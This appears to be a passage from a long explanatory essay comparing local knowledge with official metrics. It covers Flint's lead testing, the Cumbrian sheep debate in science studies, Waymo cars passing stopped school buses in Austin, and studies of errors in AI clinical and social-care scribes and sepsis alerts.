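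Detroit's water contained orthophosphate, a chemical that helps stop pipes from corroding. *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes* explains that Flint failed to continue this treatment when it switched to river water. The river water then dissolved lead and iron from the pipes. Residents could see the rust but not the lead, which has no colour or taste. Their complaints were good evidence that the water had changed but only weak evidence of lead, since water can be brown without containing lead. Still, a chemist who heard that the water had turned brown after the switch would have had reason to ask about corrosion. In October 2014, General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was rusting the parts.

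Officials answered with figures for the harms they were already tracking. The City of Flint's *July 2015 Letter to Water Customers* quoted the state's environment department, which was encouraged that trihalomethanes, by-products of disinfection, were below the limit everywhere in the latest samples. Those results gave no information about lead.

### How Flint passed its lead test

Under the federal rule on lead, a water supply exceeds the "action level" if more than 10% of its samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb), as the City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* explained. It acknowledged that some samples were above 15 ppb, but said that the city as a whole had never exceeded the action level. A city could therefore meet the standard even if some families had dangerous water.

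The percentile also depends on which water is sampled. Under the state's rule, set out in the State of Michigan's *90th Percentile Lead and Copper Calculation Supporting Document*, a resident takes the first litre from a cold kitchen or bathroom tap after the water has stood in the pipes for at least six hours. Flint also told residents to run the tap for several minutes before the six hours began, which can flush out loose lead. The first litre comes mostly from the tap and the indoor plumbing. Water that has stood in a lead pipe under the street arrives later, so Michigan has since added a fifth-litre sample to catch it (State of Michigan, *Flint maintains compliance with lead standards during major water infrastructure upgrades*, 2022).

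In the first half of 2015, the city collected 71 samples. Eight of them, or 11.3%, were above 15 ppb, which put the city over the action level. State officials then had the city leave out two of the eight. That left six high samples out of 69, or 8.7%, and the official 90th percentile was 11 ppb.

One of the two excluded samples, at 104 ppb, came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, who had been complaining about her water. The state said it excluded the sample because she had a water filter, although a filter would be more likely to lower the reading than raise it. The other came from an address that the state said was the wrong type of building. In February 2015, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the state in an email that newly reported high results had to count towards the 90th percentile. Flint Water Study (2015), a project of Virginia Tech researchers,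 published the email. In the same exchange, another EPA official, Miguel Del Toral, pointed out that Flint was required to have corrosion treatment in place.

The state could cite a rule for each exclusion, but like the man retesting the sheep, officials looked for errors mainly in the results that counted against them. They examined the low results less strictly. The rule also required the city to focus on high-risk homes, such as those with lead pipes, and Flint could not show that most of the other 69 samples came from such homes.

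### What the residents' own samples found

In August 2015, residents and the Virginia Tech team tested the water themselves. The researchers posted about 300 kits, and residents sent back samples from more than 250 homes. Residents collected the first litre from the tap, a second sample after the water had run for a short time, and a third after it had run for longer. The table compares their results with the official ones.

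| Who sampled, and when | Which homes | 90th percentile for lead |
|---|---|---|
| City, January to June 2015 | Mixed, after two exclusions | 11 ppb |
| Residents with Virginia Tech, August 2015 | Volunteers | 26.8 ppb |
| City, January to June 2016 | High-risk areas | 20 ppb |
| Residents with Virginia Tech, August 2017 | Volunteers | 7.9 ppb |

The volunteers were not a random sample, and people with bad water may have been more likely to take part. But the official test should have given the higher figure, because it was meant to focus on the riskiest homes. The Virginia Tech team later estimated that with lead pipes in half the sampled homes, the 90th percentile in August 2015 would have been about 32 ppb. The volunteers' results also fell as the water improved, and by 2017 they agreed with the official ones. That would be surprising if worried residents had simply been producing high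 readings.

By early 2016, Flint had been back on Lake Huron water for months and was adding extra phosphate, yet the City of Flint's *Flint Officials Taking Extra Steps to Inform Water Customers* (2016) reported an official lead figure of 20 ppb, almost twice that of the year before. The city was now sampling in high-risk areas, but the choice of homes may not explain the whole increase, because the returning treatment may also have shaken lead particles loose from the pipes.

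The researchers were just as cautious about good news. In *Flint Water Study Results* (August 2016), Marc Edwards, the engineer who led the Virginia Tech team, said that Flint might now be meeting the action level, but warned that the volunteers' homes were not a sample approved for regulatory purposes.

State officials at first disputed the residents' results. In September 2015, the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha compared blood tests of young children in Flint from before and after the switch. The share with raised lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. Officials disputed this too, until the state re-examined its own blood data and found the same pattern. The city went back to Lake Huron water on 16 October 2015, about 18 months after the first complaints.

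In both places, officials changed their minds because of measurements. The Cumbrian scientists gave up their forecast because the readings stayed high, and Michigan's officials backed down when blood tests supported the water tests. But in Flint, the residents' complaints led to the water tests, and the residents collected the samples. In Cumbria, nobody tested the farmers' objections, so the scientists had to run the trial to learn that it would fail.

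### Were the farmers lay people at all?

Cumbria became a standard example of lay expertise, but the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, object to the term because a layman is by definition not an expert. In their view, the farmers were experts without certificates, a small group of specialists whose knowledge of hill sheep was as esoteric as any scientist's.

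Harry Collins and Robert Evans worried about how far to extend the idea of expertise. Earlier scholars had shown that people without scientific qualifications can contribute to technical decisions, but had not said which people. If everyone is a kind of expert, calling someone an expert no longer helps anyone decide whom to believe. They argue that authority on a technical question comes from long experience of the subject. In their thought experiment, London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and have a right to a say in what happened to them, but the farmers would still have all the expertise.

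They distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to add to a field's knowledge, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold a useful conversation with the people who work in it. The farmers had the first kind in hill farming but lacked the second in radiation science. Only one side needs to be able to talk to the other, so the scientists could have learned enough about farming to make use of what the farmers knew. Failing that, a go-between who understood both could have helped. (AIDS activists in San Francisco, they note, got a hearing once they had learned the language of the science.)

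This view fits the Cumbrian record well. The farmers did better on grazing and fences, which they had dealt with all their lives, than on the origin of the caesium, where they had no experience. Collins and Evans also hold that outside their own specialism, scientists have no more to offer than other citizens, so an official who recommended straw to a hill farmer was speaking as a lay person.

Collins and Evans also give examples in which the public had too much influence. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or further rails could have made the crash more damaging. Collins and Evans also mention parents who were refusing the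 measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an alleged link with autism that had virtually no scientific support. Parents cannot tell whether a vaccine causes autism by watching one child, though they may know that child better than any doctor does.

Local knowledge can also be one-sided. Collins and Evans observe that people who live near a proposed quarry know exactly what it would do to their surroundings but may know nothing about its benefits to the wider region.

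Collins and Evans's theory is weakest on how to decide which fields are relevant. That decision has to come before anyone can pick out the experts in a field, and they admit that they have almost nothing to say about it. Yet this was much of the trouble in Cumbria, where the ministry regarded the contamination as a problem of radiation science and so did not think to consult people who knew about sheep.

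### Who decides what the question is?

Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and restated his argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). In the later article, he says he claimed that "publics know better than you think they do" and that they know some relevant things better than the experts. He denies ever having claimed that the public knows better than scientists. But he thinks the argument over who counts as an expert misses the main issue, which is who decides what the question is.

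Wynne holds that every citizen is qualified to help decide what a public issue is about, which he distinguishes from being qualified to settle the technical questions that follow. In the Cumbrian dispute, for example, officials asked when the radioactivity in the lambs would fall below the limit. The farmers also wanted to know what had been on the fells before 1986 and why nobody had measured it. These were reasonable questions that anyone could ask without understanding caesium.

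Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, also replied to Collins and Evans in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that the public takes part in technical decisions to hold experts to account and challenge how they frame problems, as well as to add expertise. Her article *Technologies of Humility* recommends that governments examine four things when knowledge is uncertain: how they have framed the issue, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and what they can learn from experience.

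Flint shows why accountability matters. The state checked whether the city met the lead rule, but residents wanted to know whether they could drink the water. Leaving Detroit's water system saved the city money and put its households at risk. *Youth Depression After an Environmental Disaster* reports that 58% of Flint's children live in poverty. In March 2015, the elected city council voted to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager had the power to refuse and did.

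Flint also shows a gap in Collins and Evans's scheme. Most residents had no specialist knowledge of water, so the scheme would count them as citizens with a stake in the decision but no technical contribution to make. Yet they did make a technical contribution, as witnesses, because reporting that water has turned brown takes only honesty and reasonable eyesight. The scheme better describes what happened next, when the Virginia Tech team acted as the kind of go-between that Collins and Evans recommend.

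Wynne and Jasanoff offer little help in deciding which of two conflicting claims is true. The farmers were entitled to ask about Sellafield, but their right to ask was not evidence of how much of the caesium came from there. Collins and Evans are more convincing on this point, and Wynne does not really dispute it, since he accepts that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training.

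The two sides do disagree about whether anyone can separate the technical part of a decision from the political part. Collins and Evans want to keep them apart, so that experts of every kind settle the technical part and citizens have a say in the political part. Wynne thinks that political choices are already built into what officials present as science, and the Flint case supports him. Leaving out two samples looked like a technical decision about which addresses qualified, but it spared the state from having to act. The choice of a 90th percentile also looked technical, but it set in advance how many families could have bad water, by allowing one home in ten to exceed 15 ppb before the state had to act.

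## What did a school district see that a robotaxi company's safety statistics did not?

Flint's residents had to collect their own water samples before anyone could check what officials told them. In Austin, Texas, the school district already had cameras on its buses when Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past them. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had statistics showing that its cars rarely hurt anyone.

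Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. The bus also swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who ignore the sign. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the system sends footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the doubtful ones. District police then review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner.

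### Nineteen violations by November

The district later released videos of 19 Waymo violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them to between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November. Officials were slow to see the pattern. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had told them nothing about Waymo cars. The district reviewed its footage because of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, when a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus as children were getting off. A phone video of it spread.

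That video also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident, reported by the media, and none reported by the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely there had been others.

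On 29 October, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 12 cases of its cars illegally passing school buses. It asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". On 20 November the district wrote again, reporting in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that the total had reached 19, or about 1.5 a week, with five since Waymo's reply. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

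The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

Waymo installed the update gradually and finished on 17 November, three days after the last of the five latest violations, so any of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The district was therefore premature in thinking that these violations proved the update wasn't working.

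### The recall and the violations after it

An incident on 1 December provided better evidence because every car had the update by then. A Waymo car passed a stopped bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Sneed's statement in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The next day, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. The recall took no cars off the road because the remedy was the update Waymo had finished installing in November.

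Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the system sometimes misclassified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. A later update gives priority to waiting for the bus.

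The company's own monitoring had also picked up an incident on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past the stop arm. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. Citations were also coming in by then, and it isn't clear from the recall report how much they prompted the analysis.

The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all for incidents from 25 September to 14 November, but the district had recorded 19 violations by then. Either at least seven had another cause, or Waymo had not connected them with the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If the first of those was in May, as the wording suggests, it came before the release that Waymo blames.

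In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. By 10 February the total was 25, according to *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column in School Transportation News.

| Date | Waymo violations in Austin since August 2025 | What was happening |
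|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 | District's first letter |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Update complete since 17 November |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | Recall decided the next day |
| 12 January 2026 | 24 | Recall filed a month earlier |
| 10 February 2026 | 25 | Federal investigations under way |

There were 19 violations in the 13 weeks before Waymo completed the update and six in the 12 weeks after it. If three of those 12 weeks were holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 per school week to 0.7. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in 16. Waymo was probably right that the update had helped, but the district was right that it had not solved the problem.

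### What happened on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, began its own inquiry in January. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one violation from video.

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle drove past. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car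 behind it followed. In all, the Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped, then moved off because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. New rules about blocking buses would not prevent that. The NTSB has yet to explain why the assistant gave that answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December about the role of remote assistants around school buses. The incident also happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo to stay off the road.

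### The second federal investigation

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, which can lead to a new recall. According to the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of "a large number of reported incidents" happened after 17 November 2025, though the total is confidential.

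That majority seems inconsistent with the counts the two districts have published. In Austin, 19 of the first 25 violations came before the update was complete. Even if all nine of Atlanta's came afterwards, the total would be 19 before and 15 after. NHTSA is therefore probably counting incidents that the public has not seen, perhaps from Waymo's own records.

A majority of incidents occurring after the update also doesn't show that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA may have counted incidents over most of a year after it. To compare the two periods, the agency would need to know how often the cars met school buses in each.

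*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, and that it promised to answer the agency's questions. In Austin, where every bus has cameras, several school months without a citation would be real evidence that the cars had improved. A lack of citations means little during the summer holidays or in a city whose buses have no cameras.

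### Why the crash statistics could not show it

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, 91% fewer that cause serious injury, and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo gave the pedestrian figure as 12 times fewer injury crashes when it announced the recall.

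None of the school bus violations in the recall report led to a collision. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so each violation added a little distance and no crashes. That would very slightly improve even a perfectly calculated crash rate for Waymo.

Federal reporting had the same gap. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, separates incidents that were reportable under the order from those that were not. For reportable incidents, the agency asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact with a "crash partner". For the others, it asked for video of the possible traffic violation. A car that passes a school bus and hits nothing falls into the second group, so the order did not require Waymo to report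 it.

In January a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A crash rate counts that collision against Waymo, even if its car did better than a person would have, but leaves out the car in Austin that drove on while a student was still in the road.

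Detecting the problem from crashes would also have taken a very long time. NHTSA says that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, so there is roughly one death for every 12 million illegal passes. This estimate is crude because some of those deaths may not have involved an illegal pass, and it leaves out injuries. But at 1.5 violations a week, Austin's Waymo cars would take well over 100,000 years to reach 12 million.

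The same calculation supports Waymo's refusal to suspend its service. If its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, taking them off the road for eight hours a day could put more people at risk than it protects, because many passengers would travel in other cars instead. This argument assumes that Waymo's illegal passes are no more dangerous than human drivers'. Waymo said that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That may be true of the car in November, since the student had already crossed in front of it, but few parents would find it reassuring. Children were visible in six of the videos that the local station KXAN reviewed.

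### One measurement against another

The district learned of the problem from its own cameras, and went looking only because a bystander in another state had filmed a car. The bus drivers, the frontline workers closest to the violations, had reported nothing, perhaps because they missed the cars while watching the children, or had seen so many drivers pass that one more didn't seem worth mentioning. A count of stop-arm violations is also a formal metric, with a legal definition and two rounds of checking, so this is not simply a case of people on the spot knowing better than the statistics.

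Waymo counted collisions and the district counted violations, so Waymo's cars could crash less often than other cars and still break this law.

The district's count has its own weaknesses. BusPatrol pays for the cameras out of the fines, so it has a reason to find violations, though the police confirm each one. Coverage is also patchy outside Austin. The Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, according to Blad, but some may have gone unrecorded.

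Local knowledge mattered more in deciding what to do. The district knew when its buses ran, so it could ask Waymo to stay away during particular hours rather than leave the city. It also knew from years of experience how drivers respond to fines. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again, Pickford said, whereas Waymo's violations continued.

That is an unfair way to compare Waymo with human drivers, because the company has about 100 cars on the road for much of the day and so has many more chances to commit a violation than one commuter. But the same software drives all of those cars, so Waymo can correct its whole fleet after the first ticket, while a commuter's ticket corrects only one driver.

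### Does Waymo do better than human drivers around school buses?

In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that the company was confident their performance was "superior to human drivers" (Education Week, 2026).

The district's totals seem to support him only if one ignores how few cars Waymo has. Waymo accounted for 25 of the roughly 8,000 violations that the cameras recorded by 10 February, or about one in 320. The School Transportation News column compares about 100 Waymo cars with 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, and calculates that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle.

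That figure is too harsh on Waymo because its cars drive more than most. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week. An average American car drives perhaps 230, so mileage accounts for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of 15 would have to come from where and when the cars drive. Some of it surely does, because many vehicles in greater Austin never go near one of this district's buses, but nobody has shown that all of it does.

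Violations should be compared per encounter with a stopped school bus that has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars broke the law at a lower rate than other vehicles only if they made up more than one in 320 of those encounters. Waymo's claim is about its updated software, so a fair test would also have to start on 17 November 2025, which leaves only six of the 25 violations.

The district's data can't supply this denominator, because its system picks out vehicles that seem to have broken the law and does not count those that stopped. A fuller count might look like the one for the stop on East Oltorf Street, where one Waymo car and at least five other vehicles encountered the bus and all of them passed it. One stop is too few to draw conclusions from, but the district could estimate how often human drivers pass stopped buses by having someone watch complete footage from a random sample of stops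 and count every vehicle. Waymo's logs should show how many times its own cars encountered a stopped school bus, and on 3 December 2025 NHTSA asked the company for each car's total.

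## What do health and social care workers notice when they use AI every day?

An *AI scribe* records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. The software logs every note, so the hospital knows how many the scribe has drafted, but not how many were wrong. Austin's school district had the opposite problem with Waymo, because it could count violations but not the occasions on which a violation was possible.

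### What 55 doctors reported

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that doctors in a large American hospital system typed into their scribe's app. Dai had led earlier work on collecting individual reports about a single system, and this study tried that idea on scribes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used one company's scribe in 50,123 outpatient appointments. They commented on 467 of those appointments, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom sent 151.

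The researchers used software to group the comments by topic. It converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups comments with similar numbers. Some of the first groups, such as praise and sentence fragments, had nothing to do with safety. The software also left 148 comments ungrouped, though some of these clearly described safety problems. The researchers removed 77 comments that were not about safety and ran the software again on the other 390, which produced clearer groups.

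The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), was about medication. Doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and tapering instructions that lacked detail. Another 59 comments were about discussions that the scribe had recorded badly, such as the risks and benefits of an operation, and 37 were mostly about statements attributed to the wrong person. About a quarter of the 390 "safety-related" comments concerned wording, names or formatting, so the label is too broad.

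The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. Notes left out symptoms of sleep disorders or the sleep centre's phone number. The group seems to reflect one sleep specialist who sent a great many comments, so its size is weak evidence that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Other specialties may have had just as much trouble but no one who reported it as often.

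As a rough correction for uneven reporting, the researchers then kept at most ten comments per doctor, a limit that affected five doctors. The sleep group shrank to 13 comments. The specialist could have written at most ten of those, so at least three came from someone else. The medication group made up 21 of the 101 remaining comments, about the same share as before, so that finding did not depend on a few prolific doctors.

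The hospital system also surveyed doctors about its scribes, and Dai and colleagues analysed 428 answers from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' products. Some said the scribe let them concentrate on the patient, prevented the mistakes they made when typing while listening, and wrote in language patients could follow. Others said it invented diagnoses and recorded vaccinations incorrectly. The researchers treat the comments as a sign that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

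### What an audit of every note found

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common errors are in AI scribes' notes. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were British GP appointments with actors as patients, American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote.

An AI model searched the notes and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different companies then reviewed these, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 errors remained in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes.

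Medication and allergy errors were the largest group here too, with 111. One note halved a patient's dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

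The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. The researchers measured this by comparing several ways of reviewing the same 1,295 proposed errors from about a fifth of the notes.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
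| Both of these, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Fox and colleagues do not regard any of these as the true rate. They also asked two clinicians to check samples. One upheld 20 of 21 errors that the models had accepted, and the other upheld 12 of 12. But when the researchers mixed in 13 possible errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, the clinicians judged all of them genuine too. Practising clinicians may apply a standard closer to the lenient one, or they may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

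The audit also doesn't show that AI scribes write worse notes than doctors do, because it didn't include any doctors' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite one company's evaluation of its own product, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the doctors'.

### How much did the doctors leave out?

If the hospital system's notes contained errors as often as the audited notes, about 15,700 of the 50,123 had at least one error, and the 390 comments covered 2.5% of those. Under the lenient standard, the share would be 0.8%.

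These percentages are rough because the settings differed. The audited scribes had no access to patient records, which can supply facts such as names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the audit's error rate falls to 24.8%. The hospital's product may also have been better or worse than the three in the audit, and real appointments are longer and messier than recorded examples.

However, most errors would have gone unreported even if the error rate were much lower. If only 5% of the hospital's notes had an error worth correcting, that would still be about 2,500 notes, more than six times the number of comments. The average doctor used the scribe 107 times, and at a 5% error rate, a doctor with that many notes would have about a 1 in 240 chance of never getting a faulty one. Some of the 415 doctors who left no comments may have used it only a few times, but that is unlikely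 to explain them all.

Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor who corrects a wrong dose before signing has protected the patient and may see no reason to tell anyone. A doctor who misses the wrong dose also sends no comment, but the mistake stays in the patient's record. A lack of comments therefore doesn't show whether doctors are catching mistakes or missing them.

The comments were more useful for showing what kinds of error to look for. Medication errors were the most common kind in both studies, although one relied on busy doctors and the other on AI models with transcripts. Doctors also know what their own patients need. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that their reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had dismissed about two-thirds of them as immaterial or unnecessary in that kind of note. They might well have dismissed a missing phone number too, but a sleep specialist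 knows whether patients will need it.

### Comments that led to repairs

A company that records how its software reached each result can trace a comment to its cause. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Canvas Medical did this with Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into its electronic health records. Hyperscribe turns a conversation into changes to the patient's chart, such as a new diagnosis or a medication order. Clinicians sent 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the company linked each one to an internal investigation.

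One clinician reported a note that was nearly perfect, but the patient had talked about her father's psychiatric problems and Hyperscribe had recorded them as hers. The software logs each of its four stages, from audio to chart entry, so the team could find which stage introduced the mistake. Its instructions for recognising speakers were vague. The team rewrote them to distinguish the patient, the clinician and the family, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Complaints of this kind then dropped to two.

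Clinicians also complained that they couldn't stop a recording while it was paused, so the company redesigned the controls. Its main test could not have revealed this problem, because it scored finished notes against criteria that clinicians had written.

Few of the investigations are known to have led to a fix. The published breakdown lists only 19 outcomes for the 107 comments. Six were improvements to the software. In seven, the company explained to customers how the system was meant to work, and the other six were requests for customisation or new features.

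Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues, some of whom work for Canvas Medical, take this as evidence that acting on comments improved the product. But these are shares of comments rather than appointments, so the error share would have fallen even if users had only started sending more praise. The company's own experiments also suggest that newer AI models may have caused the improvement. Three redesigned versions scored about the same as the original, with a median near 84%, and the score rose to about 95% only when the company adopted newer models.

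### What social workers caught

Social workers use similar tools to write up visits and meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026. The researchers covered 17 local authorities and conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. The institute's associate director, Imogen Parker, summarised the study in the Global Government Forum article *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, gave more detail in a webinar (transcript: CELCIS, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*).

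Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. They also said they could pay attention to a family instead of a laptop.

Even the workers who were most enthusiastic about AI had seen errors. One tool recorded that a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The social worker removed this before filing the record. Other tools put in the wrong names, or described the weather and somebody's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

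No interviewee said they had let errors into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Some interviewees had probably missed errors of their own and so could not report them, although the institute may have happened to interview careful workers. Social workers may therefore be better at noticing errors in other people's records than in their own.

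Some workers checked a record in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Bruff said that local authorities mostly evaluated the tools by the time they saved. By that measure, an office whose staff skim the records will look more successful than one whose staff check them closely. These records can also end up in court. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of the tools posed "significant risks" for family justice.

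Social workers noticed that some children were uncomfortable with a recording device in the room because they had had bad experiences of police interviews. Mental health workers at the American health care company Kaiser Permanente, who held a one-day strike over AI, similarly feared that patients would be less open about sensitive matters, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. An audit that checks the accuracy of notes against transcripts cannot detect this problem, because what people decide not to say appears in neither.

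### A nurse who refused to give fluids

Nurses deal with a different kind of AI, which monitors patients' data and raises alerts. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one such alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse followed the protocol and told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids immediately.

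Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that the fluid could overwhelm her system and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The doctor's decision supports his judgement, although nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The alert may have been correct, and a metric of its accuracy would then have counted the case as a success. But Hart objected to the treatment, and his reason would have been just as good if the woman did have sepsis. The danger came from a protocol under which an alert led to a treatment order without anyone checking her kidneys.

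The incident took years to reach a public register. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page dates it to 17 February 2026, so anyone who counts incidents by date will put it in the wrong year.

*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, objected to a sepsis alert about a patient. She was sure the alert was wrong because the system had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, but she needed a doctor's approval to override it.

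Beebe also doubted the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that her hospital began testing in 2023. Managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe replied that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the sensor measured, and that changes in heart rate and breathing come late. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt it. Beebe says nurses were spotting the sickest patients faster than the device. The hospital makes the weaker claim that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

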